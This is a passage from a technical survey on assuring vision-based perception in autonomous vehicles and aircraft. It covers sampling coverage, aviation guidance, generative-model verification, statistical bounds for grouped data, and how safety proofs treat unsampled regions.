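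These tests omit four of the eight combinations of the three factors, including fog on a wet road at dawn. If LaneNet fails only in that combination, they cannot reveal the failure. Three-way coverage would require testing all eight.

Testing pairs of values instead of every combination saves far more tests when there are more factors. Thirteen factors with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 27 tests, because any three factors have 27 combinations. The method works well if failures depend on only a few factors at a time, which the engineers have to assume.

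For an error envelope, each row of the table is a set of conditions under which to sample the states. With the 100-point grid from the lane-keeping example, the four rows would take 400 images and all eight combinations 800. Some studies have few enough conditions to test every combination, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their six.

Full t-way coverage does not measure how large the error is between the tests. This matters most when engineers divide a continuous quantity into categories. Suppose they had divided the landing system's ambient light and sun angle into three equal intervals each and tested one random condition in each of the nine combinations. Coverage would be 100%, but there would be a 73% chance that none of the tests fell in the glare region. Categories should therefore be narrow where the error changes quickly, and the engineers can only learn where that is by sampling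 more finely.

### What aviation guidance asks of the data

Aviation regulators have begun to set expectations for how developers cover operating conditions. Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper on artificial intelligence gives guidance for two levels of machine-learning applications, those that assist people and those that work in a team with them. EASA asks applicants to define the operating domain, show that their data are complete and representative, and check that verification leaves no unsafe gaps in the domain.

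Data are *complete* if they cover the whole operating domain, and *representative* if each condition appears about as often as it does in service. These aims can conflict, because a representative dataset contains very few images of rare conditions. Engineers can meet both by sampling each condition separately and then weighting the results, as in the earlier example of day and dawn.

Completeness is closer to what a safety proof requires, since the proof has to hold throughout the domain. But a dataset can include every category of lighting and weather and still miss the glare region, so designers also need to justify how closely they space samples within each category.

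The guidance leaves much of the sampling plan to the applicant. MLEAP, a two-year research project for EASA, studied how to check completeness and representativeness and how to handle unusual cases. It produced tools that it had tried out in practice and a grid to help developers choose a suitable method.

The formal rules are not yet final. In November 2025, Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the agency had opened a three-month consultation on guidance for trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal for 2026.

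*LARD 2.0* (2026), a landing dataset, shows what a defined domain can look like. It covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, up to 3 degrees to either side, on paths that descend at 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. It also limits the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. The domain includes the type of airport and runway, the time of day and the weather. An engineer can calculate a grid spacing for the position and angle limits because they are intervals, but weather first has to be turned into a list of categories or a set of numerical settings.

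### Choosing the parameters

All of these methods start from a list of conditions that experts have drawn up, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to identify every factor that affects perception. EASA's framework offers limited help. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a key remaining challenge is defining the operating domain for the whole system and for its machine-learning parts, and keeping those definitions consistent.

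To keep the number of samples manageable, experts may leave out factors they know matter. Li and colleagues list lens flare and surface reflectivity among the factors that affect a landing camera's images, but each of their operating domains has only two parameters. The simulated domain has light and sun angle, so it provides no evidence about landing in snow, and the Google Earth domain has light and snow, so it provides none about a change in the sun's angle.

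Experts can also choose the right parameter without understanding why it matters. Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day, but they could trace the afternoon failures to the aircraft's shadow only because their simulator happened to draw shadows. Tests over the same hours in a simulator without shadows would have missed those failures.

Any factor missing from the list of sampled parameters stays at whatever value the simulator or the test day happened to have, so the envelope supports no claim about its other values. Engineers can add the factor later if it can be measured on a scale or sorted into categories, but some differences between scenes can't be described either way.

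## Scene content and conditions that no parameter describes

A simulator has parameters for fog and sun angle, but none for the shadow of a tree, a half-worn lane marking, the vehicles in view or the look of an unfamiliar runway. Those features can change the perception error as much as fog does, so a sampling plan has to vary them in some other way.

### No coordinates and no distance

Sampling on a grid requires a parameter for each axis. Engineers could describe a straight-edged shadow on the road by its position, width, angle and darkness, but a tree's shadow would take hundreds of numbers. Vehicles are harder still, because each one in view adds its own position, heading, shape and colour, so the number of axes changes from image to image.

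A covering radius would still make sense if we could measure the distance between two scenes. Comparing their images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to the perception error. Moving a car half a dash forward along a dashed line changes many pixels but not the car's true offset. LaneNet might fit its curve to a thin strip of fresh tar beside a worn marking, even though the tar changes few pixels.

We could instead call two scenes close if the module makes similar errors in them. An error envelope needs this kind of distance. But engineers can calculate it only after photographing both scenes and running the module on them, so it doesn't help them choose what to photograph next.

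### Image generators with latent inputs

One substitute is to train a network to produce the images. In a *generative adversarial network*, a generator makes images while a second network learns to distinguish them from the training images, and the two are trained against each other. The generator's inputs are the vehicle's state and a few random numbers, called *latents*. During training, the latents come to control whatever differs between images taken from the same state, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

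Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. A small network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple formula turned the two estimates into a steering angle. The method has five steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator at random positions and headings, and reduce each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
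2. Train a generator with two latents on these images.
3. Train a smaller, simpler network to copy the generator, because verification tools can't handle the original.
4. Connect the copy to the perception network. The combined network has four inputs (two for the state and two latents) instead of 128 pixels.
5. Divide the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles over all its states and all latent values, and use them to find the reachable set.

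The aircraft provably stayed on the runway wherever on it the aircraft started, provided the heading error was reasonably small. From any start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reached a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there. If engineers bounded the two estimates in step 5 instead of the steering angle, they would get an error envelope that held for every image the generator can produce.

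The weakness is in the choice of training images. All 10,000 came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the latents mainly had to represent how much of a centreline dash was in view. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Fremont and colleagues found that their taxiing network often failed where another runway crossed the one the aircraft was on. A generator trained on a stretch without a crossing is unlikely to produce an image of one for any latent value.

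The range of the latents is also hard to interpret. Katz and colleagues trained with values from −1 to 1 but verified only from −0.8 to 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This removed 36% of the latent square. The choice was reasonable, but it was based on how the images looked, so nobody can translate ±0.8 into a list of runway conditions.

### The gap between generated and camera images

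To check whether the generator could produce what the camera would see, Katz and colleagues took each training image and searched all latent values for the closest generated image at the same state:

gap = min over z of ‖ image − G(x, z) ‖,

where G is the generator and z the latents. The share of images with a gap below a chosen limit is the generator's *recall*.

Using this measure, the researchers found a serious fault in one version of the generator, which drew only the stretches between dashes. With the version they used in the proof, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But they measured recall on the training images, which came from a simulator. The check therefore shows that the generator reproduced its training data well, but it provides no evidence about images from a real camera.

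The gap also has the same problem as pixel distance. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from white to black gives a gap of 1, and so does brightening all 128 pixels by 0.09. The first change might erase part of a marking, while the second might not affect the estimate.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that for every state and every environment, some latent value produces an image within ε of the real one. If this holds, a verifier that allows for an extra error of ε in each generated image also covers every real image. This ε is a covering radius in the space of images, with the generated images as the samples. It is at least as hard to establish as a Lipschitz constant, because it is a maximum over scenes that nobody has photographed. Ma and colleagues report no measured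 value for it.

Engineers could estimate how often the assumption holds. If 400 new, independently chosen photographs all had a generated image within ε, engineers could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.75% of such photographs lack one. This would still fall short of the theorem's requirement that the assumption hold for every image. Ma and colleagues labeled 400 photographs by hand, for a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, but they used them to train the generator.

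Their safety guarantee also covers the worst case over the latents but relies on a random sample of 2,000 starting states. Even if the verifier succeeds for all 2,000, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees safety for only 97% of starting states at 95% confidence, and only if the assumption about ε is true.

### Later generators

Much of the later work tightened the calculation. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed the same taxiing aircraft two time steps at a time, instead of rounding outwards after each one. This shrank the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240, so most of the original set came from rounding rather than from variation in the images.

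They also used a generator with four latent variables to study a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 safe, found failures in 3,463, and could not decide the remaining 39%.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) classified every cell of this problem, with 6,536 safe and 3,464 containing a failure. The paper also compared the generator's images with new frames from a driving simulator, and their structural similarity averaged only 0.449, where identical images score 1. The generator reproduced the scene's overall brightness but lost its structure, so the proof applies to images that look little like the simulator's. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the generator's training images are not public and may have shown different scenery.

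The same paper describes a trained replacement that scored 0.823 on colour images. Its only inputs are the state and the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. Engineers can understand what a proof over that range covers. But the sun's altitude is an ordinary sampled parameter, and without latents the replacement has no input for variation that no named parameter describes.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent inputs, so their network generates one image per state. They argue that latents without physical meaning make the verifier cover images the camera would never produce. Their bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a conventional generator. Some of that gain is real, because their images were also closer to the camera's. But if a worn marking and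 a fresh one can appear at the same state, a network that generates only one image must omit one of them.

They also trained the network to produce images that make the controller take the same action as it would with the real image. This compares images by their effect on the controller, which is more useful than comparing pixels, but the result is specific to that controller.

| Study | What varies at a fixed state | Image |
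|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 2 latents, ±0.8 | 8 × 16, grey |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | 4 latents, ±0.01 | 32 × 32, grey |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 latents, ±1 | 8 × 16, grey |
| Geng and colleagues | Nothing | 96 × 96, grey |
| *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* | Sun altitude, 0–90° | 32 × 32, colour |

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a *variational autoencoder*, which learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the controller, so a proof over those numbers concentrates on scenes similar to the training images, but evidence about other kinds of scenes matters most for an envelope.

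### Reconstructed scenes

A reconstruction keeps the detail that small generators lose. Engineers can fit a neural radiance field to photographs of a real place, like the one used for the racing drone's images, then place the camera at any state near the photographed ones and know its true position exactly. This makes a reconstruction a good source of samples for a dense grid over position and heading.

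The content hardly varies, though, because the model reproduces the shadows, parked vehicles and worn paint present on the day the engineers took the photographs. They can add fog or dim the picture, as Li and colleagues did for the drone, but all viewpoints in one reconstruction still sample the same place on the same day.

The rendered images also contain errors, which should grow as the viewpoint moves away from the photographs. Mitra and colleagues describe a controller that uses a radiance field to predict its camera's next images. Its designers did not account for bounds on the reconstruction error, which they left to future work. Until such bounds exist, a large perception error on a rendered image could come from either the perception module or the rendering.

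Engineers can also build a scene by hand. For scenes made of triangles, Mitra and colleagues describe a method that divides the possible camera positions into regions where the camera takes identical images. Checking one image per region therefore covers every viewpoint. The largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. Adding a shadow or vehicle changes the scene, so the calculation has to be repeated.

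### Real places and days

Of these methods, only collecting images at many real places can capture content that nobody thought to model. Engineers can space samples evenly over the distances and angles in the LARD 2.0 landing dataset, but they can only pick its runways at random or work through a list of them.

An aircraft operator may be able to sample every runway it uses, whereas cars drive on far too many roads for this. An operator that flies to 60 runways, for example, can collect images at all 60, so that none is unfamiliar. Each runway still changes with repainting, tyre marks and snow, so the operator has to keep collecting images on different days.

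If the runways are a random sample, the number of runways limits how strong a claim the results can support. Li and colleagues used aerial imagery of two airports, Heathrow and O'Hare. If an envelope had no violations at two randomly chosen airports, it could still, at 95% confidence, have violations at up to 78% of all airports. Two large international airports are also a poor guide to a short rural runway.

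Cost is the main obstacle. Mitra and colleagues note that labelled images are readily available in simulation but expensive in the real world, and suggest combining many simulated images with a few real ones. One way to do this is to fit the envelope's shape to the simulated images, then set its size by conformal prediction on the real ones. The guarantee then depends only on the real images, so a poor simulator makes the envelope wider but not invalid.

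### Why 40,000 frames can be 40 samples

Suppose engineers record 40 landings, each at a different runway on a different day, and keep 1,000 frames from each. Each flight counts as one independent draw, as with the 30 simulated landings earlier, so the 40,000 images provide only 40 draws of runway and weather.

To see how much this matters, write the error in frame j of flight i as

errorᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + wᵢⱼ.

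Here μ is the overall average, bᵢ is what the whole flight has in common because of its runway and weather, and wᵢⱼ is what varies from frame to frame. Let their variances be σ_b² between flights and σ_w² within a flight. The *within-flight correlation* is the share of the variance that comes from the flight:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

(This ρ is a correlation, not the covering radius of earlier sections.) For n frames in total and m per flight, the average error is as precise as it would be with

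n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames, which is the *effective sample size*. If ρ is 0.5, the 40,000 frames are worth 40,000 / 500.5, or about 80. Extra frames from the same flights hardly help. Ten frames per flight are already worth 73, and a million per flight would still be worth only 80.

The effective sample size of 80 describes the precision of an average, so engineers shouldn't use it in the formula for a violation-free test. That formula uses the number of independent draws, which is 40 flights here. If all 40 are free of violations, then with 95% confidence at most 7.2% of flights have one. Treating the frames as independent would give a bound of 0.0075% of frames. This is far too optimistic, because even if every frame fails at 7% of runways, there is about a 5% chance that 40 random runways include none of these. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 flights without a violation.

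The same problem affects the split between training and test data. If engineers assign frames at random, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, and the module or envelope looks better than it is. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* avoids this by assigning whole drives to one set or the other. Its 13,056 colour frames come from 240 simulated drives, each with one sun altitude, and 50 drives are used only for testing. But all 240 took place in the same simulated town, so the test results provide no evidence about performance in another town.

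### A guarantee for a new site

Ordinary conformal prediction treats all calibration frames as exchangeable, which frames from a few sites are not. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-Free Inference with Hierarchical Data*, extended it to data that come in groups. With K sites and Nₖ frames from site k, their method sets the size of an envelope as follows:

1. Score each frame as in ordinary conformal prediction.
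2. Give each frame at site k a weight of 1 / ((K + 1)Nₖ). Every site then has the same total weight, however many frames it supplied.
3. Assign the remaining weight, 1 / (K + 1), to an infinite score, which stands for the site nobody has seen yet.
4. Set the bound to the smallest score at which the weights of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α.

If a new site is exchangeable with the old ones, a randomly chosen frame from it falls within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. This holds however strongly the frames within a site are correlated, because the guarantee is for a single randomly chosen frame.

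Forty sites together have 97.6% of the weight, so with a 95% target the bound can leave out just over one site's worth of frames. Those could be every frame at the worst site or about 2.6% of the frames at every site. With fewer than 19 sites, no finite bound reaches 95%, no matter how many frames each one provides. The number of groups also depends on the claim. Forty flights to four airports count as 40 groups for a claim about a new flight to those airports, but as only four for a claim about a new airport, and four groups support at most 80%.

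The 95% is an average over sites as well as frames, so the envelope could hold on every frame at 19 of 20 sites and fail on every frame at the other. For groups of repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues also give a stricter version that limits the average squared failure rate, which penalises failures concentrated in a few groups.

To make a claim about whole flights, engineers can score each flight by its worst frame, as Waite and colleagues did with simulated runs, and apply ordinary conformal prediction to the 40 scores. At 95%, the bound is the 39th smallest score, which makes the envelope wider.

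### More frames or more sites

Suppose engineers have a fixed budget and want the most precise estimate of the average error. With K sites, one flight at each and m labelled frames per flight, the variance of their estimate is

σ_b² / K + σ_w² / (Km).

More frames reduce only the second term, while more sites reduce both. But a new site costs more than a new frame. If reaching a site costs c_s and labelling a frame costs c_f, the best number of frames per site is

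m = √( (c_s / c_f) · (σ_w² / σ_b²) ).

In an invented example, reaching a site costs as much as labelling 400 frames, and both standard deviations are 0.1 metres. The formula gives 20 frames per site. The table compares plans with a budget equal to the cost of labelling 56,000 frames.

| Sites | Frames per site | Total frames | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 80 | 0.016 m |
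| 112 | 100 | 11,200 | 222 | 0.009 m |
| 133 | 20 | 2,660 | 253 | 0.009 m |
| 139 | 1 | 139 | 139 | 0.012 m |

The plan with the most images is the least precise. The exact number of frames per site matters little, since 20 and 100 work almost equally well. This helps because engineers can only guess the two variances until they have visited several sites.

Extra sites matter even more for rare content. If 2% of runways have a confusing patch of repairs, the chance that a sample includes none of them is 45% with 40 sites and 7% with 133.

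The formula describes an average, but a claim about whole flights requires checking every frame. If only 20 of a flight's 1,000 frames are labelled, they could all miss a short violation. If satellite positioning labels each frame automatically, an extra frame costs almost nothing, so engineers can keep all the frames and spend the budget on reaching new sites. If people have to label the images by hand, they can label a few frames from every flight to fit the envelope, and every frame from a smaller set of flights to test it.

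## What unsampled regions mean for the safety proof

A finite set of samples always leaves gaps, though engineers can shrink them by labelling more frames and visiting more sites. An *interior gap* is space between samples inside the sampled region, such as the states between two grid points. An *exterior gap* is everything beyond the region's edge. In the lane-keeping example, the car is safe up to 2.0 metres from the lane centre, but Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions only up to 1.2 metres, so the strip between those distances is an exterior gap.

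A Lipschitz buffer or a percentage from random draws deals only with interior gaps. Exterior gaps can go unnoticed in software because a regression envelope is a formula that returns a centre and a radius for any state. It returns them even for a car 1.9 metres from the lane centre, where no sample supports the result.

The safety proof needs conformance only at states the real system can reach, but it needs it at all of them and under every condition in the claimed range. A gap in the sampled states therefore matters only if the car can enter it, whether the gap lies outside the sampled region or is a tiny hole inside it. Unsampled weather is harder to avoid because it can occur wherever the car is.

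### How the proof avoids a circular argument

This requirement looks circular, as Li and colleagues concede, because engineers have to choose the sampled region before they can compute the reachable set. But a crude overestimate is enough. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a region A that the car will probably stay inside.
2. Sample A and fit an envelope M there.
3. With M in place of the perception module, compute a set R(t) for each time step t that contains every state the system could then be in.
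4. Check that every R(t) lies inside A, and that every R(t) is safe.

Step 1 is a guess, and step 4 tests it. If the test succeeds and M conforms throughout A, the real car stays inside the computed sets. The proof is by induction over time steps:

- The starting state x(0) is in R(0), because R(0) contains every permitted starting state.
- Suppose x(t) is in R(t). Since R(t) lies inside A, the module conforms at x(t), so its estimate h(x(t), e) is in M(x(t)).
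- The next state is f( x(t), g( h(x(t), e) ) ). R(t+1) contains the outcome of every estimate in M(x(t)), so it contains x(t+1).

The argument isn't circular because each state depends only on earlier estimates. Conformance at the states in R(t) is enough to show that the car will be in R(t+1), and the proof uses conformance at the states in R(t+1) only after that step.

Li and colleagues give the same induction in an appendix, but they assume that A contains every state the real system can reach. Step 4 replaces that assumption with a check on sets that software has already computed. Their published algorithm compares these sets with the safety requirement but not with the sampled region, so engineers have to add this check themselves.

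The check is needed because A does not contain every safe state. If it did, a successful safety proof would also show that the car stays inside A. The lane-keeping requirement limits only the car's lateral position, so its safe states include a car facing backwards in mid-lane, which is not worth sampling.

### When one step leaves the region

A simplified lane example shows how the check can fail. Ignore the car's heading, and suppose that at each time step the controller removes half of the estimated offset while wind and road camber push the car sideways by up to 0.4 metres. If the perception error is at most ε, a car within b metres of the centre will be within

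0.5·b + 0.5·ε + 0.4

metres at the next step. The car starts within 1.0 metre, and the sampled region extends to 1.2 metres.

| Time step | Bound if ε = 0.3 m | Bound if ε = 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 1.05 m | 1.20 m |
| 2 | 1.08 m | 1.30 m |
| 3 | 1.09 m | None |
| Later | Never above 1.10 m | None |

With the smaller error, the car never leaves the sampled region and the proof succeeds. With the larger error, the car could be 1.3 metres from the centre at step 2. That bound is still valid because it depends on estimates made inside the sampled region. The bound at step 3 would depend on estimates made between 1.2 and 1.3 metres, where there are no samples, so the induction stops.

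An engineer could easily miss this. If the software kept applying an error of 0.6 metres outside the region, the bound would level off at 1.4 metres, well below the 2.0-metre limit, and the result would look like a proof of safety.

Sampling a larger region can make the proof succeed if the error there is small enough. If the error is still at most 0.6 metres out to 1.5 metres from the centre, the reachable set fits inside the new region. But if the error is up to 0.9 metres in the new strip, the bound rises to 1.5 metres at step 3 and 1.6 at step 4, so the car can leave the larger region too. Engineers may have to enlarge the region several times, and they may reach the safety limit before finding one that contains its own reachable set.

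A violation of the envelope inside the region also breaks the induction, but the proof can sometimes restart. With an error of at most 0.3 metres, the positions within 1.1 metres of the centre form an invariant, since the car cannot leave them in one step. If a car 0.2 metres from the centre gets a single estimate that is wrong by a metre, it ends up within 1.0 metre of the centre, still inside the invariant, and the proof applies again from there. From 1.1 metres, the same mistake could take it to 1.45 metres, outside the invariant.

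### A single wrong point

Dean and Recht's example of an average error of zero combines an interior gap with an exterior one. The system moves along a line according to

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), with |a| > 1,

where u is the control input. The system is unstable, because without control any offset grows by a factor of a at each step. Perception is exact between −r and r, except at a single point x̄, where it returns zero. It also returns zero at r and −r and everywhere beyond them.

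Take a = 1.5, r = 1 and x̄ = 0.6, and let the controller apply

u(k) = reference(k) − 1.5 · estimate(k).

With exact perception, the system would always move straight to the reference. The reference path is 0.6, then 0.1, then zero for good.

| Step | True position | Estimate | Reference | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
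| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 3.38 |

At step 1, the system is exactly at the faulty point. The controller receives an estimate of zero and makes no correction, so the system moves to 1.0, where perception also returns zero. From then on, the controller makes no corrections and the position grows without limit, even though every reference was well inside the interval.

For a controller like this one, which uses only the current estimate and reference, the position from step 2 onwards is a^(k−2)·r. The paper gives a^(k−1)·x̄, which matches the stated path only when a·x̄ = r, but the position diverges under either formula. If the controller also uses past references, those references can still affect the steering after step 2, so the path might need adjusting.

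The failure requires both faults. If perception were exact outside the interval, the controller would bring the system back to zero at step 3. If perception were exact at x̄, the system would never leave the interval. A test on random positions inside the interval would reveal neither fault, because the chance of drawing exactly x̄ is zero and no draw falls outside the interval.

The example assumes an unstable system, no disturbances and a reference path that leads exactly to the faulty point x̄. A stable system would drift back towards zero by itself. The error also jumps at x̄, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. With any continuous random disturbance, the chance of landing exactly on x̄ would be zero in operation as well.

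A narrow faulty interval is more realistic. Suppose perception returns zero on an interval 0.001 wide around 0.6. Under uniform draws between −1 and 1, the average error is only 0.0003. But if the system follows the same path every day, and disturbances spread its arrival evenly over a stretch 0.01 wide around 0.6, it hits the faulty interval in one run out of ten. A slightly higher second reference would then push it out of the sampled region every time. A small average error is therefore not enough to prove safety, because the system may visit the faulty states far more often than the test sampled them.

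### Plans that ignore the sampled region

Chou and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's planner ignores the limits of its data. Their method defines a *trusted domain*, where the perception error bound is valid, the controller can pull the robot back towards its plan, and the state estimator converges on the true state. The perception part of the domain comes from the range of the training data.

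The planner builds a path from short pieces. For each piece, it computes a *tracking tube* for the robot's state and an *estimation tube* for its estimate of that state. It rejects the piece if the robot or its estimate could leave the trusted domain. This applies the same containment check during planning.

With these checks, none of the three simulated robots ever left its tubes. The table shows what happened without them.

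| Simulated robot | Runs | Left the tracking tube | Left the estimation tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 150 | 90 | 101 |
| Quadrotor | 150 | 61 | 76 |
| Arm | 100 | 0 | 44 |

The arm provides the clearest evidence about unsampled states. Its dynamics are linear, so its controller and estimator work everywhere, and it could leave the trusted domain only by leaving the perception module's training range. The car and quadrotor results may have several causes. For example, some of the quadrotor's plans also included turns too aggressive for its controller to remain valid. The arm never left its tracking tube because its controller used joint sensors instead of the faulty estimates.

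The arm had to estimate three angles of the object in its gripper to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). It succeeded in all 100 runs with the trusted domain enforced, compared with 79 without it. Leaving the estimation tube invalidates the proof but does not always cause a failure, since at least 23 runs must have left the tube and still met the target.

Keeping the arm still was even worse, with only 7 successes in 100 runs. A cautious robot therefore cannot just stay where it is and may have to move to places where its perception is more accurate.

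### Controllers that stay near their data

A planner can keep the robot's path inside the sampled region, but the controller also has to keep the robot near that path. Dean and colleagues derived a condition for this from two inequalities. Let E be the largest perception error during a run, and D the greatest distance between the system and the training states it is meant to follow. Then

E ≤ E₀ + S·D

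D ≤ D₀ + G·E.

In the first inequality, S is the slope bound introduced with grid sampling, and E₀ is the largest error at a training point. In the second, D₀ is how far the system would stray from the training states if perception were perfect. G is the controller's *sensitivity*, the greatest distance that perception errors of at most 1 metre could push the system.

Distance from the data increases the error, and the error increases the distance. Combining the inequalities gives

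D ≤ (D₀ + G·E₀) / (1 − S·G),

provided S·G is less than 1. Otherwise the two effects can keep reinforcing each other, and there is no bound.

The slope bound is valid only within a radius r of the training data, so D also has to stay below r. Rearranging gives the condition in the paper's main theorem:

G ≤ (r − D₀) / (E₀ + S·r).

The derivation appears circular in the same way as the perception contract, because the error bound assumes that the system is near the sampled data. Induction over time steps again resolves the circularity.

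In the lane example, suppose E₀ is 0.05 metres, D₀ is 0.1 metres, r is 0.4 metres and the error grows by at most 0.5 metres per metre. The sensitivity can then be at most 1.2. The controller in the simplified example has a sensitivity of 1, so it satisfies the condition. The car stays within 0.3 metres of its training states, and the error stays within 0.2 metres.

The paper's theorem also bounds the error by (D₀ + E₀) / (1 − S·G), but the inequalities give (S·D₀ + E₀) / (1 − S·G). The printed bound seems to be missing a factor of S on D₀, which makes it too low whenever S is greater than 1.

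Engineers cannot reduce the sensitivity G below 1 for any controller that holds the car in its lane using only this camera. If the camera's estimate is always wrong by 1 metre, the car settles 1 metre from where it should be, however strongly it steers. S therefore has to be less than 1. If the error could change by a full metre for every metre the car moves, the estimate might not change at all, and the controller could not tell that the car had moved.

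Dean and colleagues show that this condition cannot be weakened for some systems. If the sensitivity is 1/S or more, they can construct an error function that satisfies the slope bound but prevents the system from settling at its target. A particular camera's error may be more benign, but we cannot establish that from the slope bound alone.

They then added the condition to the optimisation that designs the controller. This forces a compromise, because a controller that follows new waypoints closely also tends to be more sensitive to perception errors. Waypoints that are far apart or far from the training data make the condition harder to satisfy.

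They compared the resulting controllers with standard ones in 200 simulated runs per setting, using synthetic images of a moving circle and dashboard-camera images from the CARLA driving simulator. The standard controllers drove the system away from its training data until perception failed. The new controllers kept the system close to that data, even when perception used a feature-matching method whose error may not be smooth.

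Dean and Recht's later work gives a simpler condition for a region with one error bound throughout. If the region extends to r, and the system would stay within r_max with perfect perception, the error can be at most (r − r_max) / G. In the lane example, this allows an error of (1.2 − 1.0) / 1 = 0.2 metres. The step-by-step calculation allows 0.4 metres because it accounts for the effect of a bad starting position fading before the perception errors have fully built up.

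### Four ways to treat a gap

When the reachable set extends into an unsampled region, engineers can assume the worst-case error there, extrapolate from nearby samples, keep the vehicle out, or detect when it enters. The table applies each option to the lane example with an error of up to 0.6 metres, in which the car can leave the sampled region at step 2. Every conclusion also assumes that the envelope holds at every state within 1.2 metres of the centre and that no sideways push exceeds 0.4 metres.

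| Treatment of the strip beyond 1.2 m | What the proof can conclude |
|---|---|
| Assume unbounded error | The car stays in its lane for the first two steps. |
| Extrapolate | The car stays within 1.6 m of the centre, if the error changes by at most 0.5 m per metre in the strip. |
| Forbid entry | With stronger steering, the car stays within 1.1 m of the centre. |
| Detect and fall back | The car stays within 1.2 m, or stops within 1.8 m if a separate sensor detects every exit and the car drifts at most 0.5 m while braking. |

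**Assuming unbounded error** requires no knowledge of the gap. Suppose the steering limit lets the car move 0.9 metres sideways per step. At 1.3 metres from the centre, a bad estimate could make it steer outwards at that limit, and a push could add another 0.4 metres, taking it to 2.6 metres. The proof therefore fails at step 3. If the error inside the region were at most 0.3 metres, the car would never reach the strip, and the same assumption would not weaken the proof.

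The conformal method of Geng and colleagues automatically gives an infinite error bound to any part of the state space with too little data. It does this by adding one infinite score to the errors measured in each part. With seven parts and a 95% target, the bound is infinite for any part that fewer than 139 runs enter. This prevents missing data from being treated as accurate perception in a reachability calculation.

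**Extrapolation** extends the measured error into the strip at an assumed rate. At 0.5 metres per metre, the error could be 0.8 metres at 1.6 metres from the centre, where the car's position levels off. At 1 metre per metre, the bound grows by 0.1 metres each step and passes the lane limit at step 10.

The conclusion therefore depends on a rate that nobody has measured in the strip. Engineers have measurements on both sides of a gap between samples but on only one side of a point beyond the edge, and a lane marking may leave the camera's view just past the last sample. In Dean and Recht's tests, three methods that relied on a fixed set of training images had small errors within the area those images covered and larger ones outside it. Extrapolation is most reasonable over a short distance, in a direction where engineers know that nothing in the image will change abruptly.

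**Forbidding entry** means changing the plan or the controller. Starting the car in mid-lane would only delay its exit from the region until step 3. But if the controller removes 80% of the estimated offset at each step instead of half, the bound levels off at 1.1 metres and the car never enters the strip. This makes the steering rougher, because a perfectly centred car could then move 0.88 metres in one step, up from 0.70 metres.

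This conclusion needs no assumption about perception in the strip, but it depends heavily on the limit on sideways pushes. A push of 0.6 metres could move the car from 1.1 to 1.3 metres, where the proof no longer applies.

**Detection at run time** is useful when engineers cannot rule out such a push. The induction guarantees that the car is at most 1.3 metres from the centre when it first leaves the region, so a fallback has 0.7 metres to stop the car. The fallback must not depend on the faulty estimates.

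The camera is poor at detecting its own failures, because outside the region its estimate might show the car as perfectly centred, as in Dean and Recht's example. Engineers could trigger the fallback earlier, while the estimates are still reliable. The car can leave the region only from a position more than 1.0 metre from the centre, where the estimated offset is more than 0.4 metres, so stopping whenever the estimate exceeds 0.4 metres would catch every exit in time. But the estimate can be 0.6 metres when the car is centred, so the car would often stop unnecessarily. A separate sensor that detects the lane edge would avoid most of these false alarms.

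Li and colleagues suggest using a perception contract in reverse as a monitor, inferring the set of possible true states from an estimate. Miao and colleagues later used a similar method to control a car. With an exterior gap, however, the inferred set may omit the unsampled state the car is really in, and the car would then guard against the wrong danger.

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) instead adapts the controller when measurements fall outside the training distribution. It builds on a method that keeps a system safe as long as its perception error stays within a fixed bound, an assumption that fails in an unsampled region.

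The perception module can also keep learning during the drive. Dean and Recht tried this with ORB-SLAM, a mapping system that adds new images to its map as the car moves. With ORB-SLAM, the simulated car followed the path on which it had lost control with their original module, and in tests the system's errors were large only where something blocked the camera's view. But the system's error at a given state depends on where the car has already been, so an envelope based on the current state alone no longer describes it.
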